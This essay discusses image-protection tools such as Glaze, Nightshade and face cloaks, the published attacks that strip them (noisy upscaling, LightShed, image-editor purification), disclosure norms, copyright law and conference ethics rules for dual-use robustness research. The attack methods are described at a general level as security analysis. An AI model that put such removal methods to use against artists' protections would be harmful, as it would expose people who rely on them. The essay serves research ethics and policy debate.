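The Glaze team describes Glaze on its website as a first step that may protect artists while slower legal efforts take hold. Shan told ABC News that regulation and strikes probably have a deeper and longer-lasting effect, but that the team's tools give artists more leverage. The team also expects the tools to remain useful against small AI developers abroad, who may ignore rules that bind Microsoft or OpenAI.

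Adversarial perturbations may be most useful against an individual imitator working at home. Robots.txt doesn't stop someone from saving 20 pictures by hand, and regulators are unlikely to notice a hobbyist who trains a model on one illustrator's work. A perturbation that stops only careless imitators may still be the best protection that illustrator has, provided it doesn't lead her to post work she would otherwise have kept private.

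## Whether publishing removal methods warns users or harms them

Someone who discovers how to strip Glaze from a picture can warn artists, who may then hold back work they don't want copied. But if the warning explains the method, imitators can use it. Computer security researchers have argued about this problem for decades, and many now follow a practice called coordinated disclosure.

### How coordinated disclosure works

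A researcher who finds a flaw in a web browser reports it privately to the browser's maker. The company has a fixed period, often 90 days, to write a fix before the researcher publishes the details. By then users can install the fix, so attackers who read about the flaw find fewer machines to attack. Without a deadline, the company could keep the flaw secret forever and would have little reason to spend money on fixing it.

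The main alternative to coordinated disclosure is full disclosure, which means publishing at once. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, 2025) discusses both practices and what AI developers can learn from them. The case for full disclosure is that criminals may already know about the flaw, and that users can't protect themselves from something they haven't heard of. Coordinated disclosure relies on few criminals finding the flaw in the next few weeks.

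### What a delay can protect

Coordinated disclosure works because an update replaces the flawed program, but a new version of Glaze can't change the copies an imitator has already downloaded. Delaying publication of a removal method only delays when the imitator learns to remove the protection from those copies.

Pictures that are online but not yet copied are in a better position. If the artist replaces them with newly protected versions before the method comes out, an imitator who visits her site later will find only those versions. Future pictures benefit most, since they can carry the new protection from the start.

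The delay may put pictures posted in the meantime at greater risk. Suppose an artist has 200 pictures online and adds two a week, and the toolmaker needs 12 weeks to prepare an update. She will post 24 more pictures with protection that the researchers and the toolmaker already know is weak. If the researchers had published at once, she could have held those 24 back, but imitators could have started removing the protection from the first 200 twelve weeks earlier. The toolmaker can reduce this risk by advising users to wait for the next version before posting, without explaining why.

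### The Glaze dispute of 2024

The Glaze team had already responded to one published attack, IMPRESS. The IMPRESS developers shared their paper and code with the team, according to the Glaze website, and in December 2023 Shan and colleagues published a rebuttal based on tests with that code.

In 2024, Robert Hönig and colleagues privately told the Glaze team about noisy upscaling, an attack on Glaze, before publishing it. The team thanked them for "responsibly disclosing it" and wrote its own version of the attack for testing. Hönig's paper came out on 17 June 2024. In a public note responding to the paper, the team said Glaze 2.1 would be ready later that day and promised a stronger update in the longer term. The team didn't say how much notice it had received.

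Hönig and colleagues later gave the team their code, which produced better pictures than the team's version of the attack. So the team seems to have prepared 2.1 using a weaker copy. In ordinary software, researchers often include a working demonstration with their first report, partly to avoid this problem. Sharing the code privately at the start would have put artists at little extra risk.

On 27 June the SPY Lab, the ETH Zurich group behind the attack, published a blog post, "Glazing over security". In its summary of the post, the lab questioned whether the Glaze developers' actions were in the best interest of their users. Nicholas Carlini, one of Hönig's co-authors, published an essay, "Why I Attack", the same month, according to Metacast's *Nicholas Carlini (Google DeepMind)*. When Carlini appeared on Security Cryptography Whatever's *Cryptanalyzing LLMs with Nicholas Carlini* (2025)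 in January 2025, one of the hosts called the affair a "brief full disclosure spat".

The two sides gave artists similar advice. Carlini said on the podcast that people should use such tools but "be aware what they're actually getting", and compared them to encryption with a 70-bit key. Such a key is better than none and will delay an attacker, but a determined one will still get the data. Shan, one of Glaze's developers, told ABC News that artists shouldn't "blindly trust" the tools to solve all their problems.

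How clearly artists hear this advice still matters. The Glaze home page described version 2.1 as including "bugfixes and changes to resist a new attack", with a link for more information. An artist who read only that line would not learn that imitators could now remove the protection from many of the pictures she had already treated. In a longer note, the team was more open about the damage and expected artists to re-treat their pictures as needed.

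Toolmakers are probably in the best position to give this warning, because they can reach users through a download page and a mailing list, while few artists read security papers. A technology site was still recommending Fawkes about five years after researchers had broken it, so publishing an attack doesn't guarantee that users hear about it.

### Would imitators have found the methods anyway?

Researchers who publish attacks often argue that withholding them wouldn't keep a tool safe. On Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, Carlini argued that researchers should show how easily AI defences can be broken, because others who already know this won't publish it. An imitator with a working method gains nothing by announcing it, so if researchers don't publish easy attacks either, users see only the toolmaker's own tests.

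The LightShed team made much the same argument. Researcher Phillip Rieger told Fast Company Middle East (*Can artists really stop AI from stealing their work?*) that they were "playing nice" by informing people, because the "bad guys" wouldn't. The team had alerted the makers of the protection tools and, according to the University of Cambridge, hoped publicity would make creative workers aware of the tools' major weaknesses.

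Some imitators will probably find a removal method by themselves, but publishing one can still do harm by making a little-known method available to everyone. Whether publishing the method helps an artist overall depends on how many pictures she can still hold back.

Suppose she has M pictures online, plans to post N more, and would hold back H of those if she heard that the tool was broken. Let p₀ be the chance that someone misuses any one picture if the researchers stay silent, and p₁ the chance if they publish. Publication lowers the expected number of misused pictures when

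(M + N − H) × p₁ < (M + N) × p₀.

If she has 80 pictures online and holds back 10 of the 20 she planned to post, she is worse off when publication raises the chance of misuse by more than about 11% (p₁ > 1.11 × p₀). Someone with nothing online who would hold back all 20 can't lose any pictures to misuse, however high p₁ rises. Publication therefore mainly helps people who have posted little so far, while established artists bear more of the risk.

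The calculation leaves out the value of posting and the chance that an update will protect new pictures better. It also treats p₀ as fixed, although p₀ will tend to rise as ordinary image editors get better at removing perturbations. No study seems to have measured how often people removed these protections before and after a removal method came out.

Publishing the noisy upscaling method probably didn't make people with some technical skill much more likely to use it, because it needs only existing software. It may have had a larger effect on hobbyists who had never thought of trying it.

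### What withholding the code can prevent

Researchers can publish a removal method without making its code public. The LightShed team shares its code only for research, and anyone who wants it must email a request form to Hanna Foerster at Cambridge. But Pleimling and colleagues, who removed protections with ordinary image editors, published their code.

The Glaze team's first attempt at noisy upscaling gives some idea of what withholding code achieves. The team rebuilt the attack without the original program and reproduced the paper's results on sample pictures protected with Glaze 1.1, but its pictures came out worse. Without the code, a skilled imitator would lose some time and quality, while an unskilled one might give up.

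Rebuilding LightShed takes more work, because someone would have to run Glaze or Nightshade on a large set of pictures and then train a model on the results. Engineers at an AI company could do that, so the restriction mainly stops hobbyists and small developers. Hobbyists who want to copy one artist can use an upscaler or an image editor instead. But small developers who want to find Nightshade pictures in a large dataset have no equally simple alternative, so the restriction may keep Nightshade effective a little longer.

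The same research-only restriction blocks a use that some artists might welcome. A company could treat Nightshade as a sign that the artist refuses to have her work used for training, and use LightShed to find and discard those pictures. With the restriction in place, it would have to build its own detector.

Withholding the code for Pleimling's method would have prevented almost no misuse, because anyone who reads a summary of the paper can type the same short instructions into a public image editor. The code mostly helps other researchers repeat the tests.

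Publishing code also helps toolmakers, who need strong attacks to test their tools against. The LightShed team described its work as a chance to "co-evolve defenses", and a request form can serve that aim if toolmakers get access. Outsiders can still scrutinize restricted code, as Pleimling and colleagues did when they tested LightShed. But an artist who writes software at home might find it harder to qualify for access as a researcher.

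Researchers could announce that a tool is broken without explaining how, which would warn users while giving imitators less help. But the toolmaker could deny the claim, and nobody else could check it. Much of the Glaze dispute was about how good the pictures looked after the protection was removed, and the two sides could hardly have discussed that without sharing the method.

### Keeping a shield's code secret

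The Glaze team keeps its source code private, which gives artists some protection. Attackers have to work out how Glaze chooses its changes from the finished pictures, whereas with the code they could see those steps and compute a removal method directly against them. Even a few months' delay could cover the period when a new series of pictures earns most of its income.

Critics object to relying on that delay. Hall describes how the security community has opposed "security by obscurity", the idea that hiding how a system works protects it, for decades. The usual alternative is Kerckhoffs's principle, set out by the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except a secret key. People can replace a leaked key in seconds, and the leak affects only those who used it, whereas a leaked design affects every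 user and may take its designers months to replace.

The target style that Glaze picks at random is slightly like an encryption key. In the original tests, the software chose from roughly 280 styles, about a quarter of the 1,119 candidates. A key with 280 possible values would provide about 8 bits of security, compared with 70 bits in Carlini's example of a weak key. Even this comparison overstates Glaze's security, since an imitator can use noisy upscaling without knowing which style the software picked.

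Keeping the source code secret doesn't hide what the program does to pictures, and LightShed needed only pairs of clean and protected pictures to learn from. A developer could offer its protection tool only through a web service and limit how many pictures each person submits. Attackers would then need much longer to collect enough pairs, but artists would depend on the service staying online and would have to send it their unprotected work.

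A shield that followed Kerckhoffs's principle would need much more variation, such as the secret random element for each user that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggested for cloaks. Fast Company Middle East reported that perturbations would have to be far more random to block tools like LightShed, and that this much randomness could make pictures unrecognisable to people. Foerster said the LightShed team had thought about how to build much stronger perturbations but couldn't guarantee that nobody would break them another way.

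Closed code also makes honest testing harder. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) examined a method for making image classifiers robust and found that a bug in the evaluation code had hidden how weak it was. Carlini notified the developers, who then proposed a new component. Carlini could find the bug because the code was available. If a shield's code were closed, only an attacker might notice a similar bug, and an attacker has no reason to report it.

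Outsiders can test a closed shield by running the program, as Hönig and colleagues did with Glaze. But they can't easily tell whether a result comes from the shield's basic design or from a setting that the next version will change. Toolmakers could keep some of the benefit of secrecy by giving their code to selected researchers on terms like LightShed's. That would let them look for mistakes before artists rely on the tool, although each person with access makes a leak more likely.

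### Whether anti-circumvention law covers removal tools

Some countries ban tools for breaking the digital locks on films, music and books. No court appears to have decided whether these laws also cover programs that remove protective perturbations from pictures.

In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 has two relevant sets of rules. The first bans bypassing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and supplying tools for doing so. The second covers measures that protect a copyright owner's rights, such as the right to control copying. It bans supplying tools for bypassing these measures, but not the act of bypassing them.

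Shields such as Glaze fit the access rules badly. Under the statute, a measure controls access if opening the work normally requires information or a process that the owner has authorised, such as a password or decryption. Anyone can open a Glazed picture without either. An artist could argue that Glaze controls a model's access to her style, but copyright protects her pictures, not her style.

The other rules cover measures that limit the exercise of a copyright owner's rights. Glaze doesn't stop anyone from copying the file. PhotoGuard, which disrupts edits, has a somewhat better claim because copyright owners have the right to control adaptations of their work. Face cloaks have a weaker claim because recognising someone doesn't infringe copyright, and the photographer usually owns the copyright in a photo, not the person in it.

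Even if the law covered shields, it would not cover every program that removes them. A tool is illegal if its makers designed it primarily to bypass protection, if it has little other commercial purpose, or if someone markets it for bypassing protection. LightShed might meet one of these tests, but a general image editor or upscaler probably wouldn't. So an artist could win a case against a specialised removal tool and still face imitators using ordinary software.

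US appeals courts also disagree about whether bypassing an access control is illegal when no copyright infringement follows. That could matter for AI training, which a federal judge has found to be fair use in at least one case. If a court required a link to infringement, a company whose use of the work was lawful might be free to remove the protection before training.

The EU's 2001 copyright directive may suit shields better. It covers technology designed to prevent or restrict uses that the copyright owner hasn't authorised, such as encryption, scrambling "or other transformation" of a work, and a computed perturbation could count as a transformation. The directive requires countries to ban both bypassing this technology and the tools for doing so. But it protects only effective measures, meaning those that achieve their protective purpose, and a company could argue that a shield anyone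 can remove with an image editor doesn't qualify.

US law separately protects watermarks that identify the owner. It is illegal to knowingly remove copyright information, such as the artist's name, if the remover knows or should know that this will help someone infringe copyright. This law could cover some of the watermarks that Pleimling and colleagues removed, but it would not cover a shield that carries no information about the owner.

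Researchers generally face less legal risk if they test on their own pictures or with the artist's permission, because bypassing protection with the owner's authority isn't circumvention. The legal risk of publishing a method is less clear. In 2000 a music industry group challenged the public to remove its audio watermarks, and a team led by the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten succeeded. The next year the group warned that publishing the results could expose the researchers to legal action under the 1998 law. The researchers withdrew their paper from a conference and sued for the right to publish. The industry then said it would not sue, and they presented the work that August. A judge later dismissed their case without deciding whether the law could have barred publication.

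## How a safety researcher can weigh protective attacks

A researcher who can stop a fraudster from fooling a shopping assistant can often use the same skills to break face cloaks and clean poisoned pictures. Researchers commonly call such robustness research dual-use, though it fits only some of the term's meanings.

### What dual-use means

According to *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026), the US Office of Technology Assessment coined the term "dual use" in the 1990s to point out that technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful uses. Specialists in arms and export control still apply it to technology with both civilian and military uses. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses it more broadly for research that can do good but could also be misused to cause harm. *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language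 Generation* (2025) quotes a narrower definition from Kaffee and colleagues, "the intentional, harmful reuse of technology and scientific artefacts".

Regulators control only a small part of this work. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes two sets of export rules that cover intrusion software: a 2013 amendment to the international Wassenaar Arrangement and a 2021 EU regulation. Cloaks and purifiers don't break into anyone's computer, so they probably fall outside both. In July 2026, the US government replaced its separate policy on "dual-use research of concern" in biology, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026) defines two categories of work, both confined to the life sciences.

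Robustness research easily meets the export-control definition, since a method that helps a traffic camera recognise partly hidden cars could help a drone find partly hidden trucks. It also meets the broad definition, but most of machine learning does too, so the label doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

The narrow definition of dual use fits a purifier that an imitator takes from a security paper, but not a hardened face-search engine. When the engine identifies a protester who cloaked her photos, it is doing what its owner sells it to do, so nobody has reused or misused it. Calling work on the engine dual-use can hide the real disagreement over whether its normal use is acceptable. A lecture in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) introduces dual use by asking students to think about who the "good guys" are and whether this is always obvious.

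### Testing, building and hardening

Testing a protection tool shows people whether they can rely on it. Anyone can use a general robustness method, including people its inventor doesn't know. Hardening a named system, such as Clearview's search engine, improves one operator's product, so the researcher knows who will benefit and can refuse the job.

One project can involve more than one of these. To test Fawkes and LowKey, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a feature extractor that recognised cloaked faces, then published the code for their experiments. A face-search company could start from that code, though it would have to adapt the method to its own system. The researchers almost certainly had to do some retraining to show that retraining defeats the cloaks, but they didn't have to help a company deploy the result.

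### What conferences ask of authors

The main security conferences have changed their ethics rules almost every year. In 2025 the USENIX Security Symposium made an ethics discussion compulsory. Under its guidelines, authors had to consider ethics but did not have to follow them precisely. According to Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, the change surprised many authors and led to a rejection rate of over 20% in the first cycle, mainly because papers lacked the new ethics section.

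For 2026, USENIX required a separate ethics appendix. By default, authors had to list everyone the research might affect, including companies and society at large, describe the harms and what they had done to reduce them, and explain why they decided to do the work and publish it. They could weigh harms against benefits, ask whether the work violated anyone's rights, or do both, and had to explain their choice if the two approaches gave different answers. USENIX also asked authors and reviewers to accept that researchers should sometimes drop a project or leave finished work unpublished. The appendix became optional again for 2027, though USENIX strongly encourages it and may still reject papers on ethical grounds. USENIX expects established research approaches to need only limited analysis, so a paper on making face recognition more robust, which is an established approach, might get little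 scrutiny.

Other venues have similar rules:

- IEEE S&P's *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026* required an ethics section and expected researchers who find a vulnerability to avoid "gratuitous harm" to affected users.
- For 2027, IEEE S&P wants anyone who develops a new attack or a new privacy tool to discuss in detail whether and how people could use it for harm.
- The 2026 paper template for CCS, another leading security conference, follows the USENIX policy for that year. It adds that approval from a university ethics board is neither strictly necessary nor always enough.
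- Financial Cryptography and Data Security's *Ethics and Etiquette* considers 45 to 90 days a reasonable period between disclosing a flaw and publishing it.
- NeurIPS (2026) does not accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal, and strongly discourages work that could be used to deny people rights such as privacy. Its ethics reviewers mostly suggest changes to papers that others have flagged, and NeurIPS rejects papers on their advice only in rare cases.

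Most of these rules treat the attacker as the threat. The journal TMLR warns that a new adversarial attack might give "unbalanced power to malicious entities" and expects its inventors to offer defences. That makes sense for an attack on a bank, but publishing a way to defeat a new face cloak would remove the protection it gives its users.

The disclosure rules cause the same difficulty. Someone who invents a cloak has found a vulnerability in face recognition models, and NeurIPS tells authors who expose a vulnerability to follow the system owner's disclosure procedures. Read literally, this means telling Clearview how to fix its model. The 2026 USENIX rules are more flexible, because authors can argue for a different timeline if it serves people's wellbeing or is least likely to violate their rights. USENIX also gives the example of anonymity systems, noting that they can help people living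 under repressive regimes, that criminals can use them too, and that using them may itself attract scrutiny. This last risk applies to cloaks, since Radiya-Dixit and colleagues could detect cloaked photos almost perfectly.

Writing about these risks doesn't necessarily reduce them. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) surveyed papers on AI agents for hacking and found that 57% acknowledged that their work was dual-use, while 15% reported a concrete countermeasure. Of the 31 papers that acknowledged it, 77% reported none. Hantke and colleagues interviewed 20 security researchers, some of whom warned that too much regulation could lead authors to have language models write their ethics sections. Hantke's team proposed that conferences coordinate their rules, and started an open ethics wiki.

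No published procedure seems to exist for deciding when to build or break a protective attack, but several papers offer parts of one. Albert and colleagues want the field to rethink its goals and treat machine learning as a technology that tends to favour centralised power. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* recommends that toolmakers test their tools against people who adapt to them, and that they give users exceptionally high confidence in any tool the popular press has publicised. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues recommend writing down who moves first and who can adapt before claiming that a tool protects anyone.

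### Six questions that decide a case

The following questions combine these proposals with the conference rules. The last two go further than the published sources.

1. **Who is exposed if the protection fails?** Radiya-Dixit and colleagues raised this about people who post photos only because they trust a cloak, and Hönig and colleagues raised it about artists. A failure that lets someone copy a drawing style is less serious than one that lets a stalker find a victim.
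2. **Can capable adversaries already break it?** Hönig and colleagues argued that even low-skilled forgers could have beaten Glaze from the start, because the necessary techniques already existed. USENIX makes the general point that adversaries may discover a flaw independently. If they probably have, secrecy protects fewer people.
3. **Can users still change course?** This comes from Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' argument that nobody can alter a perturbation once someone has copied the picture.
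4. **Does the method carry over to harmful systems?** Yang and colleagues, whom Albert and colleagues quote, wrote that no technique for improving robustness can be limited to good applications. Albert and colleagues agreed but denied that this makes such techniques neutral, since a technology can still tend to benefit some people at others' expense.
5. **Who bears the damage of the protective attack itself?** Al-Maliki and colleagues would not count an attack as serving the social good if it introduced new kinds of harm. USENIX asks researchers who experiment on live services to consider the costs to the provider and its other users. Applying that rule to tools that the public will use for years is a step added here.
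6. **Is there a lesser means?** USENIX asks the same researchers to consider safer methods, even if these are harder to carry out. The extension added here is to ask this of both sides: whether the protector could get the same protection with less damage, and whether the operator could prevent that damage without removing the protection.

These questions don't produce a score. A serious answer to one can outweigh the other five, as when a failure could get someone killed.

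### What the four views would advise

The table shows the advice that seems to follow from each main view on protective perturbations. The advice is inferred, because few people who hold these views have discussed all five cases.

| Proposed work | Imperfect protection is worth having | Published images can't stay protected | Attacks can be legitimate resistance | Models should be robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
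| Publish a purifier | Tell the toolmaker first and hold back the code | Publish, so that people stop relying on the shield | Warn artists, but don't give imitators a finished product | Publish, since the method may defend other models |
| Harden a face-search engine | Decline | Show that cloaks fail and push for legal limits | Decline, and help outsiders audit the engine | Harden it if its use is lawful and errors hurt people |
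| Release a poisoning tool | Release it if it makes scraping more expensive | Warn artists that trainers may learn to filter it | Release it for use against companies that ignore refusals | Keep it in the laboratory, or release a detector too |
| Make a targeting classifier robust | Decline if it would expose people hiding from attack | No clear advice, because camouflage can change | Decide by who is attacking whom | Do it for forces that try to spare civilians |
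| Make a content filter robust | Do it, but replace the protection some people lose | Do it, since perturbed photos would fail eventually | Do it for filters against abuse, not for censorship | Do it |

### Publishing a purifier

People who hold any of the four views can support testing a shield and telling its makers and users the results. They disagree mainly about how much of the removal method to release.

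Publishing a method for removing the protection exposes artists who have already posted most of their work, and it does little for them because it is too late to keep that work offline. But withholding the method protects few pictures if the method needs only an ordinary image editor, and more if it relies on a purifier that took months to train.

Purification also has good uses. Hönig and colleagues note that researchers didn't originally develop it to remove style shields, and it might clean a fraudulent product photo before a shopping assistant sees it. But Pleimling and colleagues showed that ordinary image editors can also remove the marks that owners use to trace their pictures, so a more capable purifier could also help people steal images.

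Researchers have a less harmful option for tools like LightShed, which estimates a perturbation and then subtracts it. Because anyone who has the estimate can do the subtraction, a researcher could keep the estimate private and offer a web service that returns only "protected" or "not protected". An AI company could use the service to leave protected art out of its training data, which many artists want, and it would not give imitators clean copies.

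The case for publishing the finding is strong, particularly because a shield somewhat reduces the quality of artists' pictures even when it doesn't work. Hönig and colleagues gave this as one reason to highlight the tools' limits. They also said they weren't looking for the best possible method of mimicry. Other researchers could follow that example by stopping once they have shown that a tool fails.

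### Hardening a face-search engine

This is the clearest case for declining. If the protection fails, a stalker or a hostile government may find someone, and that person can't withdraw photos the company has already copied. The engine is the system that people are hiding from, so a researcher doesn't need to ask whether the method could carry over to a harmful one.

The second question seems to favour the company. Published experiments already show how to defeat Fawkes and LowKey, so a researcher who helps it may add little new danger. But for the same reason, the work would teach the public almost nothing, while the company would gain a product that works on more of the people who tried to avoid it.

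The best argument for hardening an engine against cloaks is that it could prevent wrong matches. A cloak that makes the engine mistake one woman for another could lead police to an innocent person. Accurate searches might also help find a kidnapped child. Someone who thinks models should be robust could reasonably give these reasons weight, especially if the engine serves only court-approved investigations.

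There is, however, a less drastic remedy for wrong matches. The operator can return no name when the evidence is weak, and police can refuse to arrest anyone on a match alone. Both measures are compatible with all four views, and they also protect people whom the engine misidentifies for reasons unrelated to cloaking.

NeurIPS's warning about work that could deny people privacy fits this case well, but it is also broad enough to cover the tests by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues. Discouraging those tests would have been a mistake, because users would have kept trusting cloaks that didn't work. It makes more sense to discourage deployment for the company than the experiment itself.

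### Releasing a poisoning tool

A poisoning tool can harm people who had no part in the dispute, such as the model's ordinary customers or a small laboratory that trained on a public dataset. A shield like Glaze does less damage, but it doesn't stop a company from training a base model on the pictures. Opt-out requests do even less damage, though companies can ignore them.

Poisoned images are also hard to withdraw. If a company agrees to pay for licences a year after an artist posts her poisoned pictures, she can send it clean files, but she can't remove the poisoned copies from datasets that other people have downloaded, including people who would have respected her wishes.

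A company could use Nightshade's method for worse purposes, such as making models associate a common word with its brand. But trainers who use LightShed can already detect almost all Nightshade images, which lowers both the danger and the benefit of releasing Nightshade.

TMLR expects an attack paper to offer defences, and here a defence can also help the artist. A detector that helps companies discard poisoned pictures would weaken the threat, but it would also keep the artist's work out of training. People with different views could therefore agree on releasing a poisoning tool together with a detector, provided companies use the detector to exclude pictures and not to clean them. Those who want poison to force companies to buy licences would probably object.

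A researcher has the best case for releasing a tool when the errors it causes are obvious and harmless. Releasing one that corrupts medical or safety information would be very hard to defend, even if an AI company had taken the data without permission.

### Making a targeting classifier robust

How a researcher weighs a protective attack depends on which mistakes they want to prevent. A classifier can miss a real military target or mistake a bus for one. Fewer misses help the armed force find things to attack, whereas fewer false targets may spare the people on the bus. A researcher can concentrate on perturbations that cause false targets and report the two error rates separately. This only partly solves the problem, because the operator can later lower the classifier's detection threshold and turn some of the improvement into more attacks.

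An army can change its defense by repainting its trucks, whereas someone whose photo a company has copied can't change the copy. Capable adversaries may also have simpler ways to fool a classifier than a computed pattern, which makes work on computed patterns less urgent for either side. A farmer trying to hide a tractor has fewer options than an army and may not know which classifier will process the overhead images.

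A general method will probably carry over between civilian and military detectors. Publishing a method that helps self-driving cars recognise pedestrians is easier to justify, even if an army later adopts it, than tuning it for a particular weapon. The NeurIPS rule makes a similar distinction based on the research's primary goal. But authors describe their own goals, and one paper could present an experiment as a way to protect civilians while another presents the same experiment as a way to find hidden vehicles.

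Supporters of all four views could accept work that makes a weapon system hold fire when its inputs look manipulated. This is also a more limited step than making the system confident about every disguised vehicle. Whether to help with more than that depends mostly on who will use the weapon and how, which a robustness test can't measure.

### Making a content filter robust

The four views come closest to agreeing here. Attackers have already got explicit pictures past commercial filters, and the people in those pictures can be seriously harmed even if they never used the service. Hardening the filter protects all of these people at once.

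A better filter would do the most harm to people who rely on MIRAGE to make their ordinary photos look forbidden, because it would let strangers edit those photos. These people can't add new protection to copies already online, and may not find out that the old protection has stopped working.

A company could avoid much of this loss by giving people a direct way to refuse edits, such as a mark in the photo that its editor checks for. Salman and colleagues proposed a similar protection service for image generators. Someone could strip the mark, so the company would also need to let people report edits of themselves. It would be best to add these measures before the new filter goes live, because the old protection may be gone afterwards.

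The method could also be used for censorship. A filter that reliably recognises disguised sexual images might, with different training examples, recognise disguised pictures of a banned protest. This risk is a reason to be careful about which governments get help adapting the method, but a weak reason to leave a commercial image editor easy to fool, because people need protection now from users who would make fake nude images of them.
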